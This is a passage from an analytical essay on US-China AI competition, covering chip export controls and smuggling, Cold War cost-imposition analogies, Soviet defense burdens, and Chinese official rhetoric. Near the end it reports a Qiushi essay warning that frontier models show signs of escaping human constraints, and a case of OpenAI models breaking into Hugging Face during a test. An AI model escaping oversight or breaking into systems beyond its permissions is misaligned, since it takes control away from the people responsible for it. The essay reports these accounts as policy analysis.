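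American officials predicted the response badly at first. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, they underestimated how far Chinese developers could get by using large numbers of weaker chips. They also relied too heavily on limiting how fast chips can exchange data, which manufacturers could evade by understating the speed. In September 2023 the Chinese company Huawei sold a phone with a 7-nanometer processor made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, although the controls were meant to stop China at 14 or 16 nanometers. (Smaller numbers indicate a more advanced process.)

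Getting around the controls is still expensive. SMIC can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip, so it has to print some layers several times with older ones. The extra steps take time and spoil more chips. Suppose a wafer, the silicon disc from which a factory cuts chips, has room for 60 large AI chips and costs $12,000 to process. If 80 percent of the chips work, each good one costs $250. If 40 percent work, each costs $500, and the factory has to process twice as many wafers to fill the same order. The shortage of chips may matter more than their price. SMIC doesn't publish its yields, so these figures are an illustration.

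Companies also get around the restrictions by smuggling, for which they pay a premium. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Part of the evidence is that China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. China counts servers by where they were made and Taiwan by where they were shipped, so the gap consists of servers that passed through other countries. Many are ordinary, unrestricted servers, but those from Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests that many contained AI chips. SemiAnalysis finds at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026.

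A leak on that scale is a failure of denial, but the markup still imposes a cost. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) mentions a markup of $2.8 million, presumably on a complete system rather than one chip. If the $11 billion is the legal price of the machines and the markup averaged half of that, Chinese buyers paid an extra $5.5 billion. That would be a noticeable expense for the companies but a small one for China.

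### The rule on remote access

Delay may hurt a rival more than extra spending does. The American government says Moonshot rented time in foreign data centers to train its models and bought systems with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). The purchases reportedly got around both American export controls and Chinese import controls.

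The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop such rentals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a license if they know chips will go to a data center that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of chip power. That equals about 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips, while developers train frontier models on many thousands. Operators can't evade the limit by dividing the chips among linked sites. Data centers that already exceed it have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States and meets certain conditions.

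Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A company might exaggerate such a problem to win chips or sympathy at home, but Moonshot also had good reason to play it down because it was considering a $5 billion share sale in Hong Kong (Constantin, *Moonshot's $5bn Hong Kong IPO and the gap in export controls*, 2026).

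Suppose that each new Moonshot model matches the best American model of six months earlier. With a release every six months, Moonshot's lag starts at 6 months and reaches 12 just before the next release, for an average of 9. With a release every 12 months, the lag grows from 6 months to 18 and averages 12. The longer interval would put Moonshot three months further behind on average, and six months further at the worst point. China's overall lag would grow by less if other Chinese companies released models in between, though the rule applies to them too.

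This forecast assumes a complete cutoff, which is unlikely while large loopholes remain. Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company can legally build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad. Chinese developers are also distilling American models, which takes fewer chips. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated distillation. If this works well, it is a cheap response to an expensive program, like the Soviet plan to spin missiles.

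### What the controls cost America and build in China

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026 and then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). These sales made up about 2 percent of the $115.8 billion in total revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter, which was about twice as much as a year earlier.

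That figure understates what the controls cost Nvidia, because it covers only the sales that two governments still allowed. Without restrictions, Nvidia would sell far more in China. But while chips are scarce, it can sell those chips elsewhere and lose little. The loss will grow if supply catches up with demand outside China.

Other companies also bear costs. Nvidia told data center customers to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China, Udinmwen reported. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Dell and Supermicro have told customers in Southeast Asia they can't deliver servers already on order. They also cite reports that operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips and that banks have put related loans on hold. Many of these costs fall on businesses in countries that Washington wants as partners.

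The largest uncertainty is how much the controls have helped Chinese chipmakers. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy on some chips, replacing a presumption that licenses would be refused with case-by-case review. Washington then approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing restricted the imports because it wants to depend less on American technology. In November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, while several major Chinese internet companies had each received only about 10,000.

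A government that turns away chips its own companies want accepts a cost, presumably to protect an industry it values. This resembles the third row of the table. China set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the controls, so it would have spent some of the money anyway. But the controls strengthened Beijing's case for the spending by showing that foreign supplies could stop, and they gave Chinese chipmakers customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

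China's chip industry cannot yet fully replace foreign suppliers. Ahmed cites immature domestic chips and software as one reason Chinese models may fall further behind. The controls therefore look most effective over the next few years, while China bears the delay and gets little from its new factories. Over fifteen years, they could look like a subsidy for a competitor. So far they have probably hurt China more than the United States, but mainly by delaying it, and American officials would have to use that delay before the advantage disappears.

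### When the United States bears the cost

China can impose costs too, and it had already done so with missiles by 2014. It had deployed more than 1,100 short-range missiles opposite Taiwan, while each American battery that could shoot down such missiles cost about $800 million and could protect only a small area. The general who commanded American air forces in the Pacific said his command was "losing the cost imposition fight" in air and missile defense. Ekman thought the United States could not afford to defend everything and should instead harden its bases and spread out its aircraft.

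In AI, cheap Chinese open-weight models put pressure on American prices. Suppose an American developer earns 100 a year, 30 of it from simple work that a free Chinese model can also do. To keep those customers, it halves its price for that work and loses 15. If the Chinese developer spent 2 on training the model, the American developer's loss is more than seven times that amount. But the customers save that 15. If two-thirds of the savings go to American customers, the United States as a whole loses only 5.

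The loss would matter more if it left American developers unable to pay for their next models, but there is no sign of that yet in Nvidia's sales. American developers also cut prices for reasons unrelated to China, since models of a given ability quickly become cheaper to run. Chinese developers undercut one another as well as the Americans, and they seem to release open models to win users, with the harm to American competitors as a side effect. As with much of the Soviet spending on air defense, it is easier to notice the cost afterward than to attribute it to a plan.

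China's government took a more deliberate step on 16 October 2026, when it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would restrict companies from deploying certain models abroad, but foreigners could still use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces, AsiaOne reported that month in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk explained in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

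With those exemptions, the draft would cost American companies little. It could even help them if the paperwork led Chinese developers to publish fewer models, easing the downward pressure on prices. Much of the burden would fall on Chinese companies that want to run their systems in foreign data centers. The commerce ministry says most AI technology will stay freely exportable and that one aim is to prevent misuse. The controls make more sense as a way to keep valuable technology at home, and perhaps to gain bargaining power, than as a way to make the United States spend more.

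A broader claim is that the rivalry draws the United States into spending too much on AI, much as SDI supposedly did to the Soviet Union. Fear of China helps companies that want permits, electricity and public money, just as Reagan's speech helped Soviet weapons designers. But American companies are also building data centers because they expect customers to pay for them, and would build many of them even if China had no AI industry. Supporting the claim would require showing how much of the spending comes from fear of China, and that it will leave little of value behind. Even then, it would be cost imposition only if Beijing had meant to provoke the spending.

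### What a pressed rival might do

A rival under pressure may cut whatever is easiest to cut, whereas cost imposition assumes that it will spend its money on something less dangerous. A safety test often needs about the same amount of compute however many chips a developer has. Suppose that testing takes 10 units of compute. A developer with 100 units can skip the tests and increase the compute left for building its model from 90 to 100, or 11 percent. If export controls reduce its total to 60, skipping the tests increases what is left from 50 to 60, or 20 percent. The shortage makes skipping tests more tempting just as the developer is worrying about falling behind. In Liu's model of a race, a follower close to dropping out takes the same kind of gamble.

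Pressure can also strengthen hardliners in the rival state. Podvig concluded that SDI mostly emboldened those in the Soviet Union who defined security as confrontation and benefited from the arms race. It also made arms control harder, since Moscow believed it could not reduce its missiles while the United States was free to build defenses against them. AI competition shows signs of similar trouble. Accusations that Moonshot copied American models and used restricted chips have raised tensions between the US and Chinese governments, and Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, treats them as a threat to cooperation on AI.

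Ekman noted that a country may want its rival to be stronger in some areas, such as control over its own nuclear weapons. An American who fears an accident with advanced AI has the same reason to want Chinese developers to be good at testing and controlling their models. Supporters of chip controls can answer that a developer with fewer chips also reaches dangerous capabilities later, and that a larger American lead gives American companies more time for safety work. This helps only if the companies use the time for safety rather than to extend their lead. Researchers have so far inferred the danger of Chinese shortcuts from theoretical models and the Cold War, and have not measured it in Chinese laboratories.

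## What limits how long each country can keep going

If no single lead settles a contest, a country can still lose by running short of money, electricity, skilled people or public support. Marshall studied this problem by asking how long the Soviet Union could keep paying for its armed forces.

He distinguished between the size and the burden of a country's military effort, which people often confused. Size is how large the effort is compared with another country's, while burden is how large it is compared with everything else the country could do with the same resources. The burden a country can carry depends on what its leaders are willing to bear as well as on what its economy can supply.

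### The Soviet defense burden

Official Soviet statistics were so few and so flawed that from the 1950s the CIA had to build its own accounts of the Soviet economy from handbooks, journals and newspapers, according to the CIA's *Watching the Bear*. By the early 1970s the CIA thought defense took 6 to 8 percent of Soviet gross national product (GNP), the country's total output. In a September 1975 letter and paper from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, Marshall told the Joint Economic Committee of Congress that 10 to 20 percent was more likely.

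Marshall's main objection to the CIA's estimates of Soviet military spending concerned prices. The CIA counted Soviet weapons, estimated what they would cost in dollars, and converted the result into rubles at rates that assumed very efficient arms factories. When its analysts checked their estimates against planning figures in Soviet publications, they found that the basic structure of a large warship cost more than twice as many rubles as they had thought. Marshall also believed that the CIA missed costs outside the defense budget. The education ministry helped pay for 75,000 to 100,000 instructors who prepared teenagers for military service, and troops in the Far East cost at least 50 percent more than those elsewhere.

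The CIA roughly doubled its estimate of Soviet military spending in 1976. Business Week reported in *THE CIA'S GOOF IN ASSESSING THE SOVIETS* that two American analysts had gone into the field and obtained evidence from classified Soviet assessments. Much of the increase came from higher prices rather than newly discovered weapons. The same tanks and ships were using more of the Soviet economy than the CIA had thought, which made the Soviet Union look weaker in a long competition. Critics of the CIA, however, took the new figures as a sign of Moscow's determination.

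Estimates of Soviet military spending never converged. According to papers released by the CIA (1982), its analysts might have to raise their figure again, from about 15 percent to about 20. *Report speculates on Soviet military spending*, a 1988 press story, gives a lower range from scholars writing for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Air & Space Forces Magazine collected three rival figures from 1989.

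| Source of the estimate | Defense as a share of Soviet GNP |
|---|---|
| CIA, before its revision | 6–8% |
| Marshall, 1975 | 10–20% |
| CIA, revised, for 1970–75 | 11–13% |
| SIPRI contributors, 1988 | 10–15% |
| Mikhail Gorbachev, 1989 | 9% |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency, 1989 | 15–17% |
| Committee on the Present Danger, 1989 | 23–25% |

Most of these people had a stake in the answer. The Committee on the Present Danger, for example, campaigned for higher American military spending. The true share was probably near the middle of the figures in the table, at least twice the American share of about 6 percent in the 1980s.

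### Whether the burden caused the collapse

Historians disagree about how much this mattered. The political scientist Andrew Busch credited Ronald Reagan's pressure in *Ronald Reagan and the Defeat of the Soviet Empire* (1997). In *Farm to Factory* (2003), the economic historian Robert Allen blamed the slowdown after 1970 partly on the arms race, which took researchers away from civilian industry, and partly on badly chosen investments. Yegor Gaidar, who ran Russia's economic policy after the collapse, stressed cheap oil and dependence on imported grain in *Collapse of an Empire* (2007). Stephen Kotkin argued in *Armageddon Averted* (2001) that the Soviet system could have survived for years longer if Gorbachev's reforms had not brought it down.

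The timing counts against Busch. Nintil, a blog on economics and science, calculates that American military spending rose 62.5 percent from its low point to its peak under Reagan, while Soviet spending rose only 12 percent in response. The Soviet military burden was already heavy and did not suddenly get much worse.

A heavy defense burden also weakens an economy slowly. Suppose the Soviet Union had moved 8 percent of its output from defense to civilian investment, and each ruble invested had added 5 kopecks to annual output. Growth would have been 0.4 percentage points a year faster, and the economy about 8 percent larger after 20 years. Even this estimate may be too high, since *Many Burdens of Defense*, a CIA study, warned that moving military research into civilian work would have required drastic administrative reform.

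Allen and Kotkin can therefore both be right. Decades of military spending left the Soviet Union poorer and less able to absorb a shock, but that spending doesn't explain why the country fell apart in 1991. An analysis of the AI rivalry also has to distinguish limits that slow a country down from limits that can stop it.

### Money

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect to invest a total of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to a calculation from their forecasts in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Adding Oracle brings the total above $800 billion. For the first time, the five companies' expected investment exceeds what their operations bring in, according to *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026). Free cash flow, the money left after investment, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year at the four companies other than Oracle.

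Borrowing helps fill the gap. The Bank of England estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, about 8 percent of all bonds from financially strong companies (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). The Bank puts their potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, including debt, leases, guarantees and purchase commitments (EconoTimes, *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure*, 2026).

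The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for instance, a chipmaker invests in an AI developer that uses the money to buy the chipmaker's chips. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both an investment and a customer. The Bank thinks such links make stress in one place more likely to spread.

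Investors can change their minds quickly. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $500 billion in market value on 29 October, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled, according to Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. Slower growth in its search business was part of the reason. A fall in share price doesn't stop construction, but companies that no longer cover their investment from their own cash must keep investors willing to lend.

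A collapse in AI investment would probably do less harm to the American economy than the amount invested suggests. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that the data center buildout has raised US output by only about 0.3 percent, because most of the equipment is imported. The stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6 percent. If both reversed, growth in the model would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter point lower in the second, a slowdown but not a recession. Furman warns that this is only one model. It may miss the financial links that worry the Bank of England.

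Furman's figures also hint at the burden in Marshall's sense. The buildout takes about 2.5 percent of US output, while other private investment has fallen from 16.8 to 16.1 percent since 2023–24. AI isn't necessarily the cause of that fall, but a data center boom can hold back housing and factories, for example by raising interest rates.

China spends much less on AI than the United States. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) projects that Chinese AI investment will double this year to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), which would make China's buildout 15 to 20 percent the size of the American one. That is about 0.6 percent of China's output, so the spending is also a lighter burden relative to the size of its economy.

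Chinese companies nevertheless feel short of money. Revenue from their AI laboratories covers less than 8 percent of this year's investment, according to *China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026), and all Chinese models together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic report. Stan (2026) reported in *China’s AI financing gap* that DeepSeek's founder said "we simply can’t afford to train the largest models". Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, expects finance to matter more than chip controls in the long run.

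The state can make up part of the difference. Wallstreetcn's *AI大战* cites Goldman Sachs figures that include a government plan to invest 2 trillion yuan in computing networks between 2026 and 2030. That is about $60 billion a year, though some of it may overlap with Rhodium's total. The state is less likely than private investors to withdraw its money in a panic, but it can also keep funding bad projects long after they would have stopped.

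A shortage of funding is the limit most likely to stop the American effort suddenly, and it already holds back private developers in China. Funding can return within a few years of a pause if investors see profits again.

### Electricity

Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that a 200-megawatt AI campus uses as much electricity in a year as about 170,000 American households. He estimates that American developers will complete 183 gigawatts of data centers between 2025 and 2032, or about 23 gigawatts a year. The United States added 48.6 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, according to the US Energy Information Administration. Most of it was solar panels and batteries, which can't run a data center around the clock by themselves.

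China added roughly 430 gigawatts that year, also mostly solar and wind, according to its National Energy Administration. Its electricity consumption grew by about 630 terawatt-hours in 2024. That increase is enough to run 70 gigawatts of data centers continuously, more than the 56 gigawatts that Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, estimate for all American data centers by the end of 2026. They count just over 24 gigawatts in China. Goldman's figures put Chinese capacity at 60 percent of American capacity in mid-2025, but published estimates of the Chinese total differ by a factor of 15.

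American delays come from the grid as much as from power plants. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in *Queued Up* (2024) that a typical power project finished in 2023 took nearly five years from its request for a grid connection, up from less than two years for one finished in 2008. Prices have also risen. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C., pays power plants to be available when needed, and that payment rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to about $270 a year later and $329 for 2026–27. PJM's independent monitor attributed much of the increase to data centers.

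A shortage of electricity slows a country's AI effort but doesn't end it. Companies can install gas turbines on site, pay more or build elsewhere. But spending more can't quickly shorten a five-year wait for power, and every further expansion faces the same wait.

China's surplus electricity is less useful while it lacks chips. It can partly compensate by using the extra power to run larger numbers of inefficient chips. If Chinese chips needed twice as much electricity for the same work, 24 gigawatts of Chinese data centers would do the work of 12 gigawatts of American ones. Abundant power makes that inefficiency tolerable, but manufacturers would still have to make twice as many chips.

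### People

MacroPolo, a think tank that studied China's economy, traced where leading AI researchers came from and where they worked. Its *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024) used papers accepted at NeurIPS, a major AI conference. Among roughly the top fifth of researchers in 2022, 47 percent had taken their first degree in China and 18 percent in the United States. But 42 percent worked in the United States and 28 percent in China. In 2019, 59 percent had worked in the United States and 11 percent in China.

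The American position therefore depends on attracting people educated in other countries, and China has become better at keeping the people it educates. Most Chinese researchers who come to the United States stay, so a fall in arrivals is a greater risk than a rise in departures. The data are four years old and cover authors of published papers, so they miss much of the work companies now do in secret.

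Governments can quickly reduce skilled immigration. In September 2025 the Trump administration announced a $100,000 fee for new petitions under the H-1B visa, which American technology companies use to hire skilled foreigners. China introduced a visa for young scientists and engineers the following month.

The effect of lower immigration takes years to appear. Suppose a country has 10,000 researchers, a tenth of whom leave the field each year, and 500 immigrants and 500 local graduates join annually. If immigration falls by half, the country has about 9,000 researchers after five years and eventually only 7,500. If the government restores immigration to its earlier level after five years, making up half the loss takes more than six further years. A shortage of researchers does not stop research suddenly, but it is slow to repair because training a researcher takes most of a decade and those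 who settled elsewhere may not move again.

### Public consent

Shortly before the November elections, Collyns (2026) observed in *Data Centers* that the surge in data center construction had supported the American economy while provoking heated opposition. On 3 November voters sided against data centers in every local measure on the subject except in Harwood, North Dakota. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) lists utility bills, water use and air pollution among the opponents' concerns.

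National polls show a broader unease. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly. The votes measure something different, since someone may enjoy using AI but oppose a noisy building nearby, or fear AI but welcome the tax revenue.

Local opposition can stop a project in a day, but it affects the country only gradually because the developer can try another town. Refusals may also push data centers into fewer places, where they would raise electricity prices and create new opponents. A state or national moratorium could quickly stop companies from building anywhere in that territory, but a later legislature could repeal it just as quickly.

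China's leaders do not have to win such votes, and Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* found people in Asia more excited about AI than people in North America and Europe. The Communist Party worries about unemployment, particularly among the young, and about losing control of information. The two court rulings against replacing workers with AI suggest that concern about unemployment can already limit how companies use it.

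Those constraints are harder to observe and can take effect more abruptly. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin, and a long crackdown on technology firms followed. Beijing also abandoned its zero-COVID policy within weeks in late 2022, after protests and an economic slowdown. A Chinese AI program could likewise appear secure and still lose support suddenly if the leadership changed its mind.

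### What survives a fall in investment

If investors lose confidence and American companies buy no new AI equipment for several years, what the country has left will depend on what it bought during the boom.

Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt campus costs $8.2 billion: $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the building and $0.4 billion for power infrastructure. Alphabet expects its servers and network equipment to last six years and its data centers seven to 40. The table is based on the assumptions that the building loses its value evenly over 25 years and the power infrastructure over 40, and that new chips do 40 percent more work per dollar each year, with old ones losing value accordingly.

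| Value in billions of dollars | New | After 3 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | 5.6 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Building | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Power infrastructure | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Total | 8.2 | 4.3 | 2.7 |

After six years, the building and power infrastructure make up almost three-quarters of a data center's remaining value, although they were only a third of the original cost. A company that still has a grid connection can restart by ordering chips, while a newcomer might wait years for electricity.

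Chips can hold their value much better than this during a shortage. Microsoft said in October that demand still exceeded supply. But investment usually falls when demand has been lower than expected, and used chips are then likely to be cheap.

A country can keep most of its capacity through a financial collapse that ruins its investors. After the telecom crash of 2000 to 2002, many companies that had laid fiber-optic cable went bankrupt, and others bought the cable cheaply and used it for years. The arrangements that Van Nieuwerburgh describes make it more likely that investors will be ruined, because repaying the long-term debt depends on uncertain demand for equipment that may soon be obsolete.

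Trained people's skills stay useful for longer than a chip does, but only if someone keeps employing them. Many Soviet scientists emigrated or left research after 1991, and no successor government could easily restart their laboratories. Paying researchers through a slump may be one of the cheapest ways for a government to preserve its position.

A long contest favors spending on power lines, generating plants and education over buying as many chips as possible today, but only up to a point. A substation in the wrong place is a poor investment however long it lasts, and a data center needs chips to train models. If the contest ends in two years, chips are the better purchase, because a power line that takes five years to build would be finished too late to help.

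### Whether AI can pay for its own growth

Supporters of the sprint view can reasonably reply that AI earns money, whereas the Soviet army consumed resources and produced little that anyone could sell. If AI also speeds up economic growth, each round of investment could pay for the next. Brookings' *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (2026) examines whether AI could repair the federal budget.

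AI revenue is growing quickly. Amazon expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic together report roughly $107 billion a year, judging from the comparison with Chinese models. The five big cloud companies are investing more than seven times as much. If that revenue doubled every year while investment grew by 25 percent a year, revenue would match investment in a little over four years. If revenue grew by 50 percent a year and investment growth stayed the same, it would take eleven. These estimates leave out the cloud companies' other AI revenue, which could make the date earlier, and the cost of running the models, which could make it later.

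There is much less evidence of wider growth. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that companies producing AI models had grown extremely fast but that the effect on national productivity still appeared small. They attributed the recent improvement in productivity to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Most of their analysis dates from June 2026, and much better models have appeared since.

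Growth would also ease some of the four limits more than others. More revenue would directly ease the shortage of money. AI that does researchers' work would reduce the need for scarce people, as has already begun to happen in programming. AI would do less to ease the shortage of electricity, because better software can make data centers more efficient but can't quickly manufacture electrical transformers or obtain permits. Public consent could become harder to win if growth put many people out of work.

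People who see the rivalry as a sprint can answer that these resources don't have to last. If a decisive threshold is two years away, the United States needs only enough money, power and patience to get there, and it probably has them. But a government that spends as if the threshold were near, and turns out to be wrong, will face the next decade with old chips, large debts and voters who have already begun to object.

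## How China's leaders and analysts describe the competition

How fast the United States needs to move depends partly on what China is trying to do, and Americans often guess at that. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes people in the AI industry who say they aren't China experts and then defend a strategy that depends on China's behavior. Schlesinger called one common error mirror-imaging, which means assuming that a rival thinks as you do. Americans tend to see China as sprinting if they expect a decisive threshold, and as a patient rival if they don't.

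Chinese documents can correct such guesses, but their authors write for particular readers. Marshall's warning about Soviet military journals applies here too, because what a government publishes can differ for years from what it builds.

### Targets in the plans

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation AI Development Plan. The plan called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025, and become the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. It also called for China's core AI industry to grow to more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025, and 1 trillion (about $150 billion) by 2030.

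China's 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan set goals through 2030, but it also called AI a new focus of international competition and aimed to build a first-mover advantage for China. Its long horizon alone is therefore not proof of patience. The plan was published five years before Washington's chip controls, when Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's best chips, so Beijing's interest in both putting AI to use and leading in it predates the controls.

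The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 puts even more emphasis on using AI. The State Council wanted new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach an adoption rate above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030, with a fully "intelligent" economy and society by 2035. None of these targets concerns model capability. The adoption targets are also hard to check, because the rate could count people, companies or devices. If it counts people who use generative AI, the share would have to rise from 36.5 percent in June 2025 to 70 percent in about two and a half years. Local officials will probably report that they met the targets, because they are under pressure to do so and have some freedom in how they count.

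The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, continues the AI Plus policy. The policy is based on China's plentiful data, complete range of industries and many places to apply AI, according to a passage reprinted in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a discussion in the Communist Party magazine Hongqi Wengao (红旗文稿). Chan (2026) testified to a House committee, in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, that the plan also prioritizes "embodied AI", meaning AI in robots and other machines, and promises "extraordinary measures" to overcome export controls, especially on semiconductors.

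Chan told the committee that AGI is not Chinese policymakers' goal, yet he compared their chip program to the Manhattan Project. The same government can plan for gradual adoption of AI in hospitals and factories while it runs a crash program to make chips, so the marathon description fits only part of Chinese policy.

### What state media tell different readers

On 30 October 2026 People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, called AI competition a marathon and urged readers to take a long-term view. The commentary responded to a comparison that had spread online in China. According to it, 55 percent of Chinese use of AI models, measured in tokens, went to short dramas and video generation, while 58 percent of American use went to programming, research and business automation. People concluded from this that China had once again turned gunpowder into fireworks.

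The newspaper replied that token counts measure what customers consume but omit much of what a country invests. It supported its call for patience with evidence that China was working at the frontier, citing the use of AI in fusion research, on the country's space station and in early drug development. It also noted that science and technology come first among the AI Plus priorities, and pointed to a Shanghai laboratory's "AGI4S" program, whose name combines general AI and science.

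The word "marathon" was meant to reassure Chinese readers who feared that their country was wasting its chance. Like Tseng's footrace, it referred to how long the contest would last. The commentary did not argue that the contest has no end or that nobody could win it. An earlier version by 余 (2026), *把“火药”做成“烟花”？* (Yu Xuan, "Turning gunpowder into fireworks?"), already online on 21 October, admitted that Chinese AI faced "challenges and shortcomings", but the 30 October version dropped "shortcomings".

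Foreign readers get a different message. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), published in the state-run English-language weekly Beijing Review, is a signed opinion column by Edemilson Paraná, though it is often taken for an official rejection of the metaphor. Paraná accepted that the two countries have a real technological rivalry but argued that calling it a "race" intensifies it. If each side believes that the other will exploit any restraint to get ahead, both speed up. American restrictions then encourage Chinese self-reliance, and Chinese advances encourage further restrictions. This argument is close to the logic of the racing models and doesn't depend on any view of China's intentions.

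*技术问题政治化，美国霸权老套路*, a People's Daily commentary published on 16 September 2026, insists that AI must not become an arena for a zero-sum contest. It was responding to an accusation by three American agencies that Chinese companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale. A government facing such charges has an obvious interest in describing AI as a shared project.

At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping compared AI to a legendary horse that can cover a thousand *li* in a day and said it should run both fast and steadily, according to People's Daily's *让人工智能这匹千里马跑得又快又稳* (2026). Unlike a sprint or a marathon, this image does not imply a particular pace, so officials can quote it in support of almost any.

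### The intelligence explosion in a Party journal

The 16 November 2026 issue of Qiushi, the Communist Party's journal of theory, carried *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the real challenges of global AI governance") by 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and could even threaten human survival.

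*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the post cautions that the essay may express the journal's view without signaling a change in policy. Some Chinese readers also take the key term, *zhineng baofa*, more loosely, as a burst of intelligence.

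The warning takes up one sentence of a long essay. Qing Yuan gave more space to deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and the gap between rich and poor countries, and blamed "certain countries" for export controls and exclusive clubs. The proposed remedies start with uncontroversial cooperation in areas such as weather warnings and disaster relief. The essay does not call for slower development. It appeared three days before Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen, so US officials may have been among its intended readers.

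Still, the sentence was deliberate. The journal's editors ran the passage again eleven days later in 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026). Chinese official media had already covered the subject in January, when a People's Daily commentator and a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences discussed why superintelligence was attracting attention around the world (彭 and 曾, 2026, *为何全球关注超级人工智能*).

In July the Qiushi website published 钟言 (2026), *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong Yan, "Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), an essay about how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. The essay explained Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that turns the whole earth into paper clips. It quoted experts who fear a loss of control and one who thinks they exaggerate, and leaned toward the first group. It concluded that AI governance should speed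 up while development continues, and offered the break-in as an example of what happens when Washington leaves AI to the market.

The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) reported that Beijing rejected Silicon Valley's warnings as "fearmongering" in September. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) explains that Beijing saw the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. A government can believe that the danger is real and also suspect the motives of a rival who warns about it. The Chinese texts show that some Party theorists have considered an intelligence explosion, but they don't establish that China's leaders expect one soon or think the first country to reach it would dominate the rest.

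### Laboratories with larger ambitions

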